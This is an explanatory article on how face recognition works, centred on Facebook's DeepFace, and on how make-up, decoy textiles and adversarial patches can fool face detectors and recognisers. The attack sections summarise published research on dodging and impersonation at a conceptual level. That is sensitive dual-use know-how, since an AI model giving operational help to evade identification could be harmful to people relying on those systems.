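# DeepFace and the anti-face: how face recognition learns identity and how adversarial patches and styling attack it

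## How does a face recognition system get from a photograph to a name?

Face recognition software works out whose face appears in an image. Phones use it to unlock for their owner, border kiosks to compare a traveller with a passport photograph, and police to look for a suspect among people they have arrested before. Work on it began in the 1960s, when Woody Bledsoe, Helen Chan Wolf and Charles Bisson had a human operator mark points such as the pupils and the corners of the eyes on each photograph. A computer then compared twenty distances between the marks. Modern systems use a neural network, a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers to fit examples. It learns what to measure from labelled photographs, so nobody has to mark the points or choose the measurements by hand.

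One of the best-known of these networks is DeepFace, which Facebook researchers presented in 2014. People who don't want to be recognised have looked for an "anti-face", a look designed to stop software from finding or matching their faces. The word first meant make-up and hair that kept software from finding a face, but many people now use it for any look that defeats recognition. The two senses differ because finding a face and matching it are separate tasks.

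### Detect, align, represent, compare

*DeepFace*, the paper by Taigman, Yang and colleagues that introduced Facebook's system, divides the usual process into four stages: detect, align, represent and classify. In most systems today, the last stage compares the face with stored faces.

First, a program called a detector scans the image and marks where each face is, without identifying anyone. Next, in a step called alignment, software rotates and scales each face so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. DeepFace does this by locating six points on the eyes, nose and mouth and shifting the image until they land on six fixed anchor positions. It then fits a three-dimensional model of a head to 67 further points to correct for faces turned to one side.

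Much of DeepFace's accuracy depends on alignment. Taigman and colleagues measured this on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of web photographs of celebrities, where the task is to decide whether two pictures show the same person. With no alignment, DeepFace was right on 87.9% of pairs. Flat alignment raised this to 94.3%, and a single network with the three-dimensional step reached 97.0%. The paper's headline figure of 97.35% comes from several networks combined. People looking at the same cropped faces scored 97.5%.

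In the third stage, the recogniser turns the aligned picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The system compares this embedding with one or more stored embeddings and reports a match if any is similar enough.

The detector and the recogniser are different programs with different weaknesses. The detector learns what all faces have in common, while the recogniser learns what distinguishes one face from another. The recogniser receives only the faces that the detector finds, so a look that hides a face from the detector also prevents recognition. If the look fails to hide the face, the recogniser may or may not be able to match the wearer.

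Failures before the comparison also happen by accident. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software that British police use to search their national database. The laboratory's staff had to intervene manually for 28 photographs with odd results. For some, the software had reported that it could not find the eyes. For others, it had recognised the wrong person because of a small second face in the background. A better embedding would not have prevented either problem.

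The name DeepFace can also refer to Serengil's *deepface*, an open-source Python library unrelated to Facebook's project. It is a wrapper for about ten recognisers and about ten detectors. Users pick one of each, and the library runs the whole process. One of the recognisers is a re-implementation of Facebook's DeepFace. This version scores 69.0% in the library's own measurements, against the 97.3% that the original researchers reported. Serengil attributes such gaps to differences in face detection and image preparation, and to re-implementing models whose trained weights were never released. An experiment that "fooled DeepFace" may therefore have fooled any of the library's recognisers, none of which is the one Facebook ran. From here on, "DeepFace" means Facebook's 2014 system, and "the Python library" means Serengil's.

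### What it means for two faces to be similar

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow from a fixed starting point. Training pushes arrows for photographs of the same person towards the same direction and arrows for different people apart. The individual numbers need not correspond to features a person could name, such as the width of a nose.

The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at a right angle. To compute it for embeddings *a* and *b*, multiply the numbers pairwise, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

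cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

DeepFace in its simplest form does just this. It first scales every embedding to length 1, so the division drops out.

In an invented recogniser, each embedding has only three numbers. Real embeddings are far longer: two versions of FaceNet, a recogniser in the Python library, use 128 and 512. Anna's first photograph gives (2, 1, 2), her second (2, 2, 1), and Ben's photograph (0, 3, 4). Anna's embeddings both have length 3, the square root of 4 + 1 + 4, and Ben's has length 5. Multiplying Anna's two embeddings number by number and adding the products gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Dividing that by both lengths gives a similarity of 8/9, or about 0.89. For Anna's first photograph and Ben's, the products add up to 0 + 3 + 8 = 11, and the similarity is 11/15, or about 0.73.

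The system labels two images as the same person if their similarity is above a set threshold.

| Pair | Similarity | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna 1 and Anna 2 | 0.89 | match (right) | no match (wrong) |
| Anna 1 and Ben | 0.73 | match (wrong) | no match (right) |
| Anna 2 and Ben | 0.67 | no match (right) | no match (right) |

A threshold of 0.80 would get all three pairs right. Such a value is easy to find with three photographs, but with millions there may not be one.

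A similarity score measures only how alike two faces look. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers included a pair of identical twins, and the scores between them fell in the range typical of two photographs of one person. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading a score of 0.89 as "89% certain". It comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition software. Each developer picks its own scale, some from 0 to 1 and others up to 10,000, and the same score can mean something else after a software update.

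### Two tasks and two errors

Verification checks one face against one claimed identity. A phone does this when it compares the face in front of it with the embedding it stored at set-up. Identification searches for one face in a gallery of many, with no identity claimed. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the British test, police in Britain run around 25,000 such searches a month against some 19 million photographs of people in custody.

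Either task can go wrong in two ways. A false match occurs when the system matches photographs of two different people, as with Anna and Ben at 0.70. A false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person, as with Anna at 0.90. (For searches, testers call these false positive and false negative identifications.) False matches arise mainly because some people's faces are built alike, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, and they occur even with pristine photographs.

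Poor pictures lead to more false non-matches. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a vendor's summary of NIST's results as of October 2026, reports median rates across developers, with thresholds set to allow one false match in 100,000 comparisons. The median software missed 0.44% of true pairs among police mugshots, and 13.17% when one of the two pictures came from an unattended border kiosk. None of these people was trying to hide, so any experiment with an anti-face also needs to report how often the system fails on the same camera when nobody wears anything special.

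Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, because more pairs of photographs score below it, both those of different people and those of the same person. The National Physical Laboratory's test of the Cognitec software shows this trade-off unusually clearly. Laboratory staff searched photographs of 401 volunteers against about 180,000 reference images, sometimes with the volunteer's own picture included and sometimes without it.

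| Threshold | Person in the gallery: search found them | Person not in the gallery: search returned someone anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

The averages hide large differences between groups. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for White women who were not in the gallery returned a wrong person 0.1% of the time, compared with 9.9% for Black women. The same threshold is therefore stricter for some groups than for others, and NIST notes that a system usually can't adjust its threshold to the person in the picture.

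The more the two sets of scores overlap, the worse the trade-off. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found no overlap on the same photographs. Pairs showing different people scored at most 3,051 on Idemia's scale, and pairs showing the same person scored at least 3,981, so any threshold in the gap gave no errors. Most of those photographs were clear and well posed, though, and the gap could narrow or close on worse ones.

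Identification is the harder task because the system must give a low score to every stranger in the gallery, not just one. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* suggests a false match rate of one in 10,000 as a sensible setting for a phone. At that rate, a single search of 19 million photographs would produce about 1,900 false matches. Real search systems are more complicated than a series of separate comparisons, but this estimate shows why a phone's threshold isn't used for a police database.

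The system's owner chooses the threshold by deciding which error is worse. A false non-match on a phone means typing a passcode, but a false match in a police search can get the wrong person locked up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States up to March 2026. A strict threshold also gives police fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that British police chiefs raised the threshold for the national database in 2024 after learning that the software was biased. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained of lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later. Those two percentages don't show how many of the lost leads were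 correct.

### When someone causes the error on purpose

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The alteration often looks trivial or meaningless to people because it exploits what the model has learned to measure rather than what people notice. On a digital image, it can be a faint change to many pixels. A person in front of a camera cannot edit pixels, so physical attacks often use an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern confined to one area and computed to change the model's output.

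Attacks on face recognition differ in their aim:

- **Dodging** stops the system from matching a person to their own stored image. Anna puts on patterned glasses, and the office door no longer recognises her.
- **Impersonation** makes the system match a person to someone else. Ben puts on a different pair, and the door opens for him as Anna.

They differ too in what the attacker knows about the target:

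- In a **white-box** attack the attacker has access to the model's inner workings. Ben has a copy of the door's recogniser and can calculate how each change to his glasses would move his embedding.
- In a **black-box** attack the attacker has no such access. Ben can only stand at the door and see whether it opens.

A black-box attacker cannot inspect the target model, so they often develop the attack on a surrogate, a model of their own that stands in for the target. They hope the attack will transfer, meaning that it will also work on the target.

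How hard it is to dodge recognition or impersonate someone depends on the system's stages and its threshold. A dodger can defeat either the detector or the recogniser, since the software can't match a face it never finds. An impersonator needs the detector to work, and then has to move the embedding towards one particular person. With the invented numbers and a threshold of 0.80, Anna has to lower her similarity to her own stored photograph from 0.89 to below 0.80, while Ben has to raise his from 0.73 to above 0.80. If the owner of the door raises the threshold to 0.90, Anna dodges without any disguise and Ben's task becomes much harder. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that have the intended effect, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model and the threshold.

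## What was the original anti-face, and how did it hide a face from a detector?

Adam Harvey, an artist then studying at New York University, developed the original anti-face make-up and hairstyles in 2010 for his master's thesis, CV Dazzle, short for "computer vision dazzle". The name comes from First World War dazzle camouflage, bold shapes that navies painted on ships to make their size and heading hard to judge. Harvey explains on his project page, *CV Dazzle*, that people should still see the face while the software misses it.

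On the project's website, *Computer Vision Dazzle Camouflage*, Harvey captioned a photograph of one look "Anti Face" and wrote that a person can block detection by creating an anti-face. The caption also names the intended target, the Viola-Jones face detector. It came free with OpenCV, a popular library of image software, and many products relied on it, so a look that defeated the detector could work against many of them.

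### How the Viola-Jones detector finds a face

*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) described a face detector that could process 15 small video frames a second on an ordinary computer of the time. The detector slides a square window across a grey-scale picture, decides at each position whether the window contains a face, and then repeats the scan with larger windows. One set of test photographs contained 507 faces and 75 million windows, so the detector had to be fast and reject nearly every window.

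The detector measures each window with rectangle features. The simplest kind adds up the brightness of the pixels in one rectangle and subtracts the total for the rectangle next to it. On most faces, the band across the eyes is darker than the band across the cheeks, so a pair of rectangles in those places gives a large difference. On a blank wall, the difference is near zero. A window of 24 by 24 pixels has room for about 160,000 features of different sizes, positions and arrangements (Viola and Jones, 2004, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*).

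Adding up the pixels afresh for every rectangle would take too long. The detector first makes a table called an integral image, in which each entry is the sum of all the pixels above and to the left, including the pixel at that spot. Here is a picture of nine pixels and its integral image:

| Pixel brightness | Integral image |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 6 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 5, 12, 21 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 12, 27, 45 |

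Suppose the detector needs the sum of the four pixels at the bottom right, 5 + 6 + 8 + 9. It takes the total for the whole picture, 45, and subtracts the top row, 6, and the left column, 12. Both include the top left pixel, so it adds that pixel back once: 45 − 6 − 12 + 1 = 28. Summing any rectangle takes four look-ups, however large it is.

A single feature makes a poor detector, so Viola and Jones call it a weak classifier. It compares one brightness difference with a cut-off and votes "face" or "not a face". A training method called AdaBoost combines many of these votes. It picks the feature that best separates example faces from other images, gives more weight to the examples that feature got wrong, and then picks the feature that does best on the reweighted examples. The first features it chose had error rates between 10% and 30%. Later ones had error rates between 40% and 50% because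 the examples were harder.

More accurate features count more in the final vote. A feature with weighted error rate *e* has a weight of log((1 − *e*)/*e*), which is about 2.2 at 10% error and 0.4 at 40%. The first feature AdaBoost selected compared the eyes with the upper cheeks, and the second compared the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

A vote among 200 features found 95% of faces but also accepted about one in 14,000 windows without a face. Viola and Jones wanted a rate closer to one in a million. More features would have helped, but they would also have slowed the detector, which already took 0.7 seconds to scan a small picture.

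Their solution was a cascade, a series of votes that starts with ones using very few features. A window rejected at any stage is removed for good. The first stage uses only two features, passing nearly every face and rejecting about half of all other windows. The second uses ten features and rejects 80% of the non-faces. The full detector had 38 stages and 6,060 features, but because most windows were rejected early, the average window needed only about ten feature calculations.

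To find the share of faces that survive the whole cascade, multiply the shares that survive each stage. The same goes for other windows. With 20 stages that each pass 99% of faces and 50% of other windows, the results are:

- faces: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82%
- other windows: 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095, or about one in a million

This multiplication also makes the detector vulnerable. If make-up cuts the chance of passing one stage from 99% to 10% and leaves the other 19 unchanged, the chance of detection falls from 82% to about 8%. If the face is certain to fail that stage, the chance is zero, because no later stage can bring back a rejected window. A look that lowers the chance of passing every stage to 90% leaves a 12% chance of detection. In practice, the detector examines each face through several overlapping windows of slightly different sizes, so a look has to make the face fail in nearly all of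 them.

### Turning the detector's ideal face inside out

To design a look, Harvey first searched for the patterns of light and dark that the detector scored most highly. He used a genetic algorithm, a program that generates many candidates, keeps the best, varies them and repeats. The highest-scoring images showed that the detector relied heavily on dark areas around the eyes, darkness under the nose, a steady nose bridge and facial symmetry.

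Harvey then used make-up and hair to reverse some of the light and dark areas. If a normally light area becomes darker than its neighbour, the brightness difference changes sign, and features that rely on it count against a face. The detector works on grey-scale images, so only the lightness of a colour matters. The look only has to push the score below the cut-off at one stage.

OpenCV came with several trained versions of the detector, called profiles. Harvey published results for five looks against three profiles for faces seen from the front and one for faces seen from the side:

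| Look | Default frontal | Frontal "alt" | Frontal "alt2" | Side view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hidden | hidden | hidden | found |
| 2 | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| 3 | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| 4 | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| 5 | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden |

The looks succeeded in 19 of 20 combinations, which is good evidence that hair and make-up alone could defeat this detector. It is much weaker evidence about how they would perform on the street, because Harvey tested still photographs with the pose and lighting of a passport picture. He warns that overhead light moves the shadows and can change the result. The table also has no row for the same models without make-up, which matters most for the side-view profile because it might have missed some of these faces even without it.

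### HyperFace and the use of decoys

In a later project, Harvey left the face alone and changed its surroundings. *HyperFace* describes a textile pattern full of false faces, which he developed with the studio Hyphen-Labs and showed at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2017. He built the pattern from shapes that score very highly on OpenCV's default frontal profile. Software that keeps only the largest or most confident detection might then pick a false face on the wearer's scarf. The Next Web (2017) quotes him calling this "oversaturating an area with faces".

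Whether HyperFace works depends on what the software does after detection. Harvey writes that the decoys reduce the score of the real face, but in Viola and Jones's design a window's score depends only on the pixels inside it. A scarf outside that window can't lower the score. It can only add a higher-scoring window nearby, and a system that analyses every face it finds will still analyse the real one. Decoys can still cause errors. In the British police software test, a small second face in the background accidentally led to a wrong match.

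Harvey says HyperFace doesn't make anyone invisible to face recognition. He never sold the pattern, because its value as camouflage was temporary and has now passed.

### Why the looks stopped working

Harvey's designs exploited a few fixed profiles that much of the industry shared. By his account, security systems dropped the Viola-Jones detector for neural networks between about 2013 and 2016. These networks learn their own features instead of selecting from a predefined set of rectangular patterns, and they train on far more varied pictures. Viola and Jones trained their detector on 4,916 upright faces seen from the front. WIDER FACE, a dataset for training neural detectors, has 393,703 labelled faces, including many that are partly covered, turned away, badly lit or wearing makeup.

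Reversing a few light and dark areas is therefore much less likely to hide a face. Since 2016, Harvey has advised against using looks 1 to 5, and he suspects that photographs of them have ended up in training sets. In 2020 he presented two new looks aimed at neural networks, but his results table stops at look 5.

In *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?*, Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie (2016) uploaded pictures to Facebook and recorded which faces its detector found. This is the closest thing to a test of dazzle make-up on the site. The detector found the face in their example of dazzle make-up, and one behind a "privacy visor", glasses with infrared lights meant to wash out the face on camera. It missed some faces with each method, but the paper gives no rates, so this shows only that dazzle make-up could fail.

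Wilber and colleagues tested Facebook's detector on faces partly covered by ordinary clothing. In one laboratory collection, it found 99.5% of uncovered faces, 96.4% of those with sunglasses and 88.0% of those with scarves over the mouth. In another collection, where the scarves usually covered the nose as well, it found 57.0%. The eyes still mattered to this detector. When the researchers digitally covered them with a thick black bar, it found 21% of faces, and with a white bar only 2%. Wilber and colleagues suggest that a white bar removes the dark shadows around the eyes, the same cue that AdaBoost had selected first for Viola and Jones.

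Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021) provide better numbers for painted faces in *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems*. They collected 500 pairs of web photographs, each showing a person with and without facial tattoos or paint, and ran two open-source detectors, dlib and MTCNN, and one commercial detector on them. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which each detector found no face.

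| Share of face covered | dlib | MTCNN | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Less than a third | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| One to two thirds | 6.6% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| More than two thirds | 13.6% | 20.4% | 13.6% |

These figures slightly understate the effect, since the detectors sometimes marked something that wasn't a face. MTCNN still reported a face in about four out of five of the most heavily covered pictures, so bold face paint is not enough by itself. A design aimed at one of the detectors might do better, because nobody designed this paint or these tattoos to fool software.

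### Patches against neural detectors

Neural detectors also have weaknesses, but finding them usually takes computation. Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, computed grey patterns, printed them, and wore them on the cheeks or on a medical mask. MTCNN, like Viola-Jones, is a cascade, but it is made of three small neural networks. The first proposes windows that may contain a face, and the other two check and refine them. The attack targeted only the first network. A face that fails there never reaches the other two.

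They recorded people at close, medium and long range, and MTCNN missed faces much more often when people wore the patches. But the conditions favoured the attackers, because the attack was white-box and they computed the patches from pictures of the people who would wear them. They say the patches don't transfer well to other people.

Detectors such as RetinaFace find faces in a single pass, so they have no early stage to disable. Patches can also defeat single-pass detectors. In *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019) computed a single patch to work on any face and digitally pasted it over about a quarter of each face. They counted a face as found only if the detector's confidence was above 0.99. Without the patch, the detector found 73.4% of faces at this strict setting in the easiest part of the WIDER FACE test pictures.

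Random noise of the same size reduced the detection rate to 54.9%, and a picture of a lemon reduced it to 53.4%, so covering part of the face had an effect by itself. The researchers then adjusted the pixels of both images step by step to lower the detector's confidence in the real faces. The detection rate fell to 2.7% with the patch that started as noise and 0.1% with the one that started as a lemon, so most of the effect came from the computed pattern. The test was entirely digital, however, and a printed patch also has to work at different angles and distances and in different light.

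The finished patches looked like faces, whatever picture they had started from, and the detector often marked the patch itself as a face. They combined two effects Harvey had sought separately: hiding the real face, as in CV Dazzle, and offering a false one, as in HyperFace. Photographs of real faces worked less well. When one of three such photographs was pasted on instead, the detector still found 30% to 40% of faces. Yang and colleagues also made patches that hid the real face without creating a false one.

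Companies now sell clothing that they say confuses face recognition. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, sees no reason to trust such products without serious testing. He points out that a new version of the software could make even a design that passed ineffective, which is what happened to looks 1 to 5.

### How the anti-face became linked to DeepFace

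Harvey made his first four looks in 2010 and the fifth in 2013, before Facebook's researchers presented DeepFace in 2014. The looks targeted a detector rather than a recogniser such as DeepFace, though people often repeat that an anti-face blocks DeepFace.

The link between the anti-face and DeepFace comes from Wikipedia's article on computer vision dazzle, which says that the technique attempts to block detection by technologies such as DeepFace "by creating an 'anti-face'". It cites an article that Janet Burns published on AlterNet in April 2015. In Raw Story's reprint, *The anti-surveillance state*, Burns writes that an anti-face can hide a person's identity from recognition software, "be it the FBI's or Facebook's", but mentions DeepFace only in separate passages about Facebook's training data and the system's accuracy. The words quoted from Wikipedia don't appear in the reprint. They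 match a sentence on Harvey's website, which is about blocking detection and doesn't mention DeepFace.

Others had blurred the distinction between detection and recognition before Burns. Dazed's *How to hide from Big Brother* (2014) credits Harvey with the term "anti face" and describes OpenCV as facial recognition software. Harvey blurred it too. He promised for the 2010 thesis show that CV Dazzle could prevent "face detection, tracking and recognition", and in The Kernel's *The rise of the anti facial recognition movement* (2014), he attributes its success to a vulnerability in "2D face recognition".

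The claim is partly true, because a look that hid someone from Facebook's detector would also have kept that picture from DeepFace. But fooling Viola-Jones is little evidence that a look would fool Facebook's detector, which found the dazzled face that Wilber and colleagues uploaded. They also point out that Facebook could ask a user's friends to name a face it had detected but not recognised. A friend could therefore still name someone whose look fooled only the recogniser.

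Harvey now clarifies on his own page that the original designs targeted face detection, and that detection and recognition are different algorithms that need different designs. On the project's website, he suggests asking "does design X work against algorithm Y?" instead of "does it work?" He doesn't rule out a look aimed at a recogniser, which would have to change the embedding of a face that the detector has already found.

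## How does DeepFace turn a face into a list of numbers?

After a detector finds a face, DeepFace converts the raw colours of its pixels into 4,096 numbers, using a method it learns in training. When Taigman and colleagues built it, the leading recognisers described each face with tens of thousands of measurements, most of them designed by hand. DeepFace's design depends on alignment, because the network requires each part of the face to be in a fixed place.

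### Turning every face to the front

The flat correction moves six points on the eyes, nose and mouth to fixed positions. A program's first estimate of these points is rough, so it looks for them again in the corrected picture and repeats the process until little changes.

This straightens a tilted head but can't correct for one turned to the side. Turning the head makes one half of the face look narrower than the other, and scaling or rotating a flat picture can't restore the proportions. DeepFace therefore uses a generic three-dimensional head, averaged from a collection of scans, on which the researchers marked 67 points by hand. A second program finds the same 67 points in the photograph.

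The software then works out how a camera would have to view the generic head for its points to fall where they do in the photograph. Eight numbers describe this camera, and the 67 points supply 134 coordinates, so an exact fit is normally impossible. The software picks the camera with the smallest loss:

loss = *r*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *r*

Here *r* lists the differences between the points in the photograph and the points the camera predicts, and Σ records how unreliable each point tends to be. Points on the outline of the face are hard to place, so errors there count for less.

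Some of these differences come from the simplified camera model, and some from the person smiling or talking. Others reflect the shape of the person's face, which a recogniser needs, so DeepFace adds the differences to the target positions. If the tip of someone's nose sits four pixels lower than the generic head predicts, the long nose stays long after the software turns the head. Moving all 67 points to their predicted positions would give everyone the same face shape.

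Finally, the software divides the face into triangles with corners at the 67 points and stretches each triangle into its new position. It can fill in triangles the camera couldn't see by blending in their mirror images from the other side of the face.

### The network, layer by layer

The network receives the straightened face as a colour picture of 152 by 152 pixels. Its first layer slides small filters across the picture. Each filter is a grid of weights. The network multiplies each pixel under the grid by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. The rectangle features of the Viola-Jones detector work similarly, but their weights are fixed at plus or minus one for whole rectangles, whereas DeepFace learns every weight.

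The table shows how a face passes through the network. The C layers are convolutional, so they use the same filters everywhere in the picture. M2 shrinks the picture. The L layers are locally connected, which means they use different filters at each position. Each output of an F layer depends on every number in the layer before it.

| Layer | Operation | Size of output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
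| C1 | 32 filters of 11 × 11, shared | 142 × 142 × 32 | 11,616 |
| M2 | largest value in each 3 × 3 area | 71 × 71 × 32 | none |
| C3 | 16 filters of 9 × 9, shared | 63 × 63 × 16 | 41,472 |
| L4 | 16 filters of 9 × 9 at each position | 55 × 55 × 16 | 62.7 million |
| L5 | 16 filters of 7 × 7 at each position | 25 × 25 × 16 | 7.8 million |
| L6 | 16 filters of 5 × 5 at each position | 21 × 21 × 16 | 2.8 million |
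| F7 | full connection | 4,096 | 28.9 million |
| F8 | full connection | 4,030 | 16.5 million |

The weights add up to about 119 million, slightly below the "more than 120 million" parameters that Taigman and colleagues report. Over half of them are in L4. Each L4 filter covers 9 × 9 positions in each of the 16 maps that C3 produces, so it has 9 × 9 × 16 = 1,296 weights, and 16 filters have 20,736. A convolutional layer would need only those 20,736 weights, but L4 learns a separate set of 16 filters for each of its 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions, so it has 3,025 × 20,736 ≈ 62.7 million weights.

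Sharing filters across an image makes sense when the same pattern could appear anywhere, as a cat could in a photograph. In an aligned face, the area between the eyes and eyebrows is always near the top, looks very different from the area between the nose and mouth, and is much more useful for telling people apart. Separate filters let the network measure different things in the two places. They take no more computation than shared filters, but they need far more training data because the network has to learn each set separately. They also make the network dependent on alignment, because the filters learned for eyes won't be applied to an eye that is in the wrong place.

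M2 keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so an alignment error that shifts a detail by a pixel or so has little effect. Taigman and colleagues used this step only once because repeating it would have blurred the exact position of fine details.

By L6, each output depends on a patch of 74 by 74 pixels, about half the width of the picture. F7 then combines information from the whole face, so it can relate features that are far apart, such as the position of the eyes and the shape of the mouth.

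After every layer with weights except the last, the network replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU, or max(0, *x*). On average, 75% of the values in the top layers are zero, which would leave about 1,000 of the 4,096 numbers in F7 above zero for a typical face.

### Learning faces by naming 4,030 people

Taigman and colleagues used an unusually large set of 4.4 million photographs from Facebook users, showing 4,030 people with 800 to 1,200 pictures each. People had labelled the faces, and about 3% of the labels were wrong. The researchers kept back the most recent 5% of each person's pictures for testing, so the network had to recognise people who were slightly older than in its training pictures.

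The training task was to name the person in each photograph. F8 gives every one of the 4,030 people a score, which is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in F7. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If *o*ₖ is the score for person *k*, that person's probability is

*p*ₖ = exp(*o*ₖ) / Σₕ exp(*o*ₕ)

where the sum runs over all the people. The training loss, known as cross-entropy, depends on the probability given to the right person:

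*L* = −log *p*ₖ

With only three people and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the photograph shows the first person and 2.41 if it shows the third. A network that gave all 4,030 people the same probability would have a loss of 8.3.

After each batch of 128 photographs, the training program calculated how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and adjusted all the weights to reduce it. It went through the whole collection about 15 times in three days, making roughly half a million adjustments. The program also set random values in F7 to zero, a technique called dropout, to stop the network relying too heavily on a few numbers.

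F8 outputs probabilities only for the 4,030 people in the training set, even when the face belongs to someone else. DeepFace therefore discards F8 after training and uses the 4,096 numbers in F7 as the embedding. F8 could only take weighted sums of these numbers, so training had to produce numbers whose weighted sums could separate thousands of people. Numbers that distinguish 4,030 people this way may also distinguish people outside the training set.

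DeepFace's training loss does not guarantee that two photographs of a stranger will end up close together in the embedding, because it never compares photographs with each other and involves only people in the training set. Later recognisers use margin losses, which set a stricter condition on how far apart people must be. The evidence that DeepFace's embedding works on strangers comes from tests on people outside the training set.

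Taigman and colleagues first used the held-back photographs to test what the network needed. The full network misidentified the person in 8.7% of them, though some of these errors may have been mistakes in the labels.

| Change to the network or its training | Error on held-back photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7% |
| Half of the photographs | 10.9% |
| A fifth of the photographs | 15.1% |
| A tenth of the photographs | 20.7% |
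| C3 removed | 11.2% |
| L4 and L5 removed | 12.6% |
| C3, L4 and L5 removed | 13.5% |
| Flat alignment only | 9.5% |

Cutting the training data to a tenth raised the error more than removing three layers did. With only about 100 pictures of each person, the network memorised them and was less accurate on new ones. The error was still falling at the full 4.4 million photographs, so the researchers expected a larger collection to reduce it further. The three-dimensional step made less difference here, perhaps because the network had trained on pictures of each person from many angles.

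### Three ways to compare two embeddings

Before comparing embeddings, DeepFace normalises them in two steps. It divides each of the 4,096 numbers by the largest value that number reached in training, so that a number with a wide range doesn't dominate the others. (If the largest value is below 0.05, it divides by 0.05 to avoid inflating tiny values.) It then divides the whole list by its length:

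*f*(*I*) = *G*(*I*) / |*G*(*I*)|

Here *G*(*I*) is the embedding of image *I* after the first step, and the result always has length 1. Taigman and colleagues normalised the numbers to make the embedding less sensitive to lighting. Brightening a picture tends to increase many of the embedding's values together, and dividing by the length removes much of that effect.

The simplest way to compare two faces is to take the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which requires no further training. ReLU leaves no negative numbers in an embedding, so the similarity lies between 0 and 1, and no two faces can have embeddings that point in opposite directions.

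The second comparison, the weighted χ² (chi-squared) distance, gives some of the 4,096 numbers more influence than others:

χ²(*f*₁, *f*₂) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ (*f*₁[*i*] − *f*₂[*i*])² / (*f*₁[*i*] + *f*₂[*i*])

The program learns the weights *w*ᵢ from pairs of photographs labelled "same person" or "different people". Dividing by the sum makes a difference count for more when both values are small. Values of 0.01 and 0.03 add 0.01 to the distance before weighting, while values of 0.11 and 0.13, which differ by the same amount, add less than 0.002.

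The third method uses a Siamese network, two identical copies of DeepFace that each process one photograph. It takes the absolute difference between the two embeddings, number by number, and learns how much each difference should count:

*d*(*f*₁, *f*₂) = Σᵢ αᵢ |*f*₁[*i*] − *f*₂[*i*]|

Unlike the χ² method, it also adjusts part of the network that produces the embeddings. The benchmark supplied only about 9,000 photographs for training, and at first the network overfitted to them. To train it properly, the researchers had to collect 30 pictures each of another 100,000 people.

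### How close DeepFace came to human accuracy

The main test was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,323 web photographs of 5,749 celebrities, arranged in 6,000 pairs. As far as the researchers could tell from the name labels, none of the people in the training data appeared in it.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepFace without alignment | 87.9% |
| Full alignment, with simple hand-designed features in place of the network | 91.4% |
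| DeepFace with flat alignment only | 94.3% |
| One DeepFace network, cosine similarity | 95.92% |
| Best earlier system | 96.33% |
| One DeepFace network, weighted χ² | 97.00% |
| Three networks with different versions of the picture | 97.15% |
| The same three and a Siamese network | 97.25% |
| The same four and four more DeepFace networks | 97.35% |
| People looking at cropped faces | 97.53% |

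The 95.92% result is the best evidence that the embedding works on people outside its training data, because DeepFace achieved it without training on the benchmark. The best earlier system, which had adapted to the benchmark photographs, scored slightly higher. DeepFace surpassed it only after learning the χ² weights from benchmark pairs.

The exact contribution of the three-dimensional step is unclear because Taigman and colleagues don't specify which comparison method produced the 94.3% accuracy for flat alignment. The gain is 1.6 percentage points if they used cosine similarity and 2.7 if they used weighted χ². Either way, aligning the face at all improved accuracy more than switching from flat to three-dimensional alignment did. Without alignment, parts of the face could fall outside the image the network received.

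Using eight networks instead of one corrected only about 21 of the 6,000 pairs. The combined system got about 159 wrong, compared with 148 for people. That gap is smaller than the standard error of DeepFace's result, so "close to human" fairly describes its performance on this benchmark.

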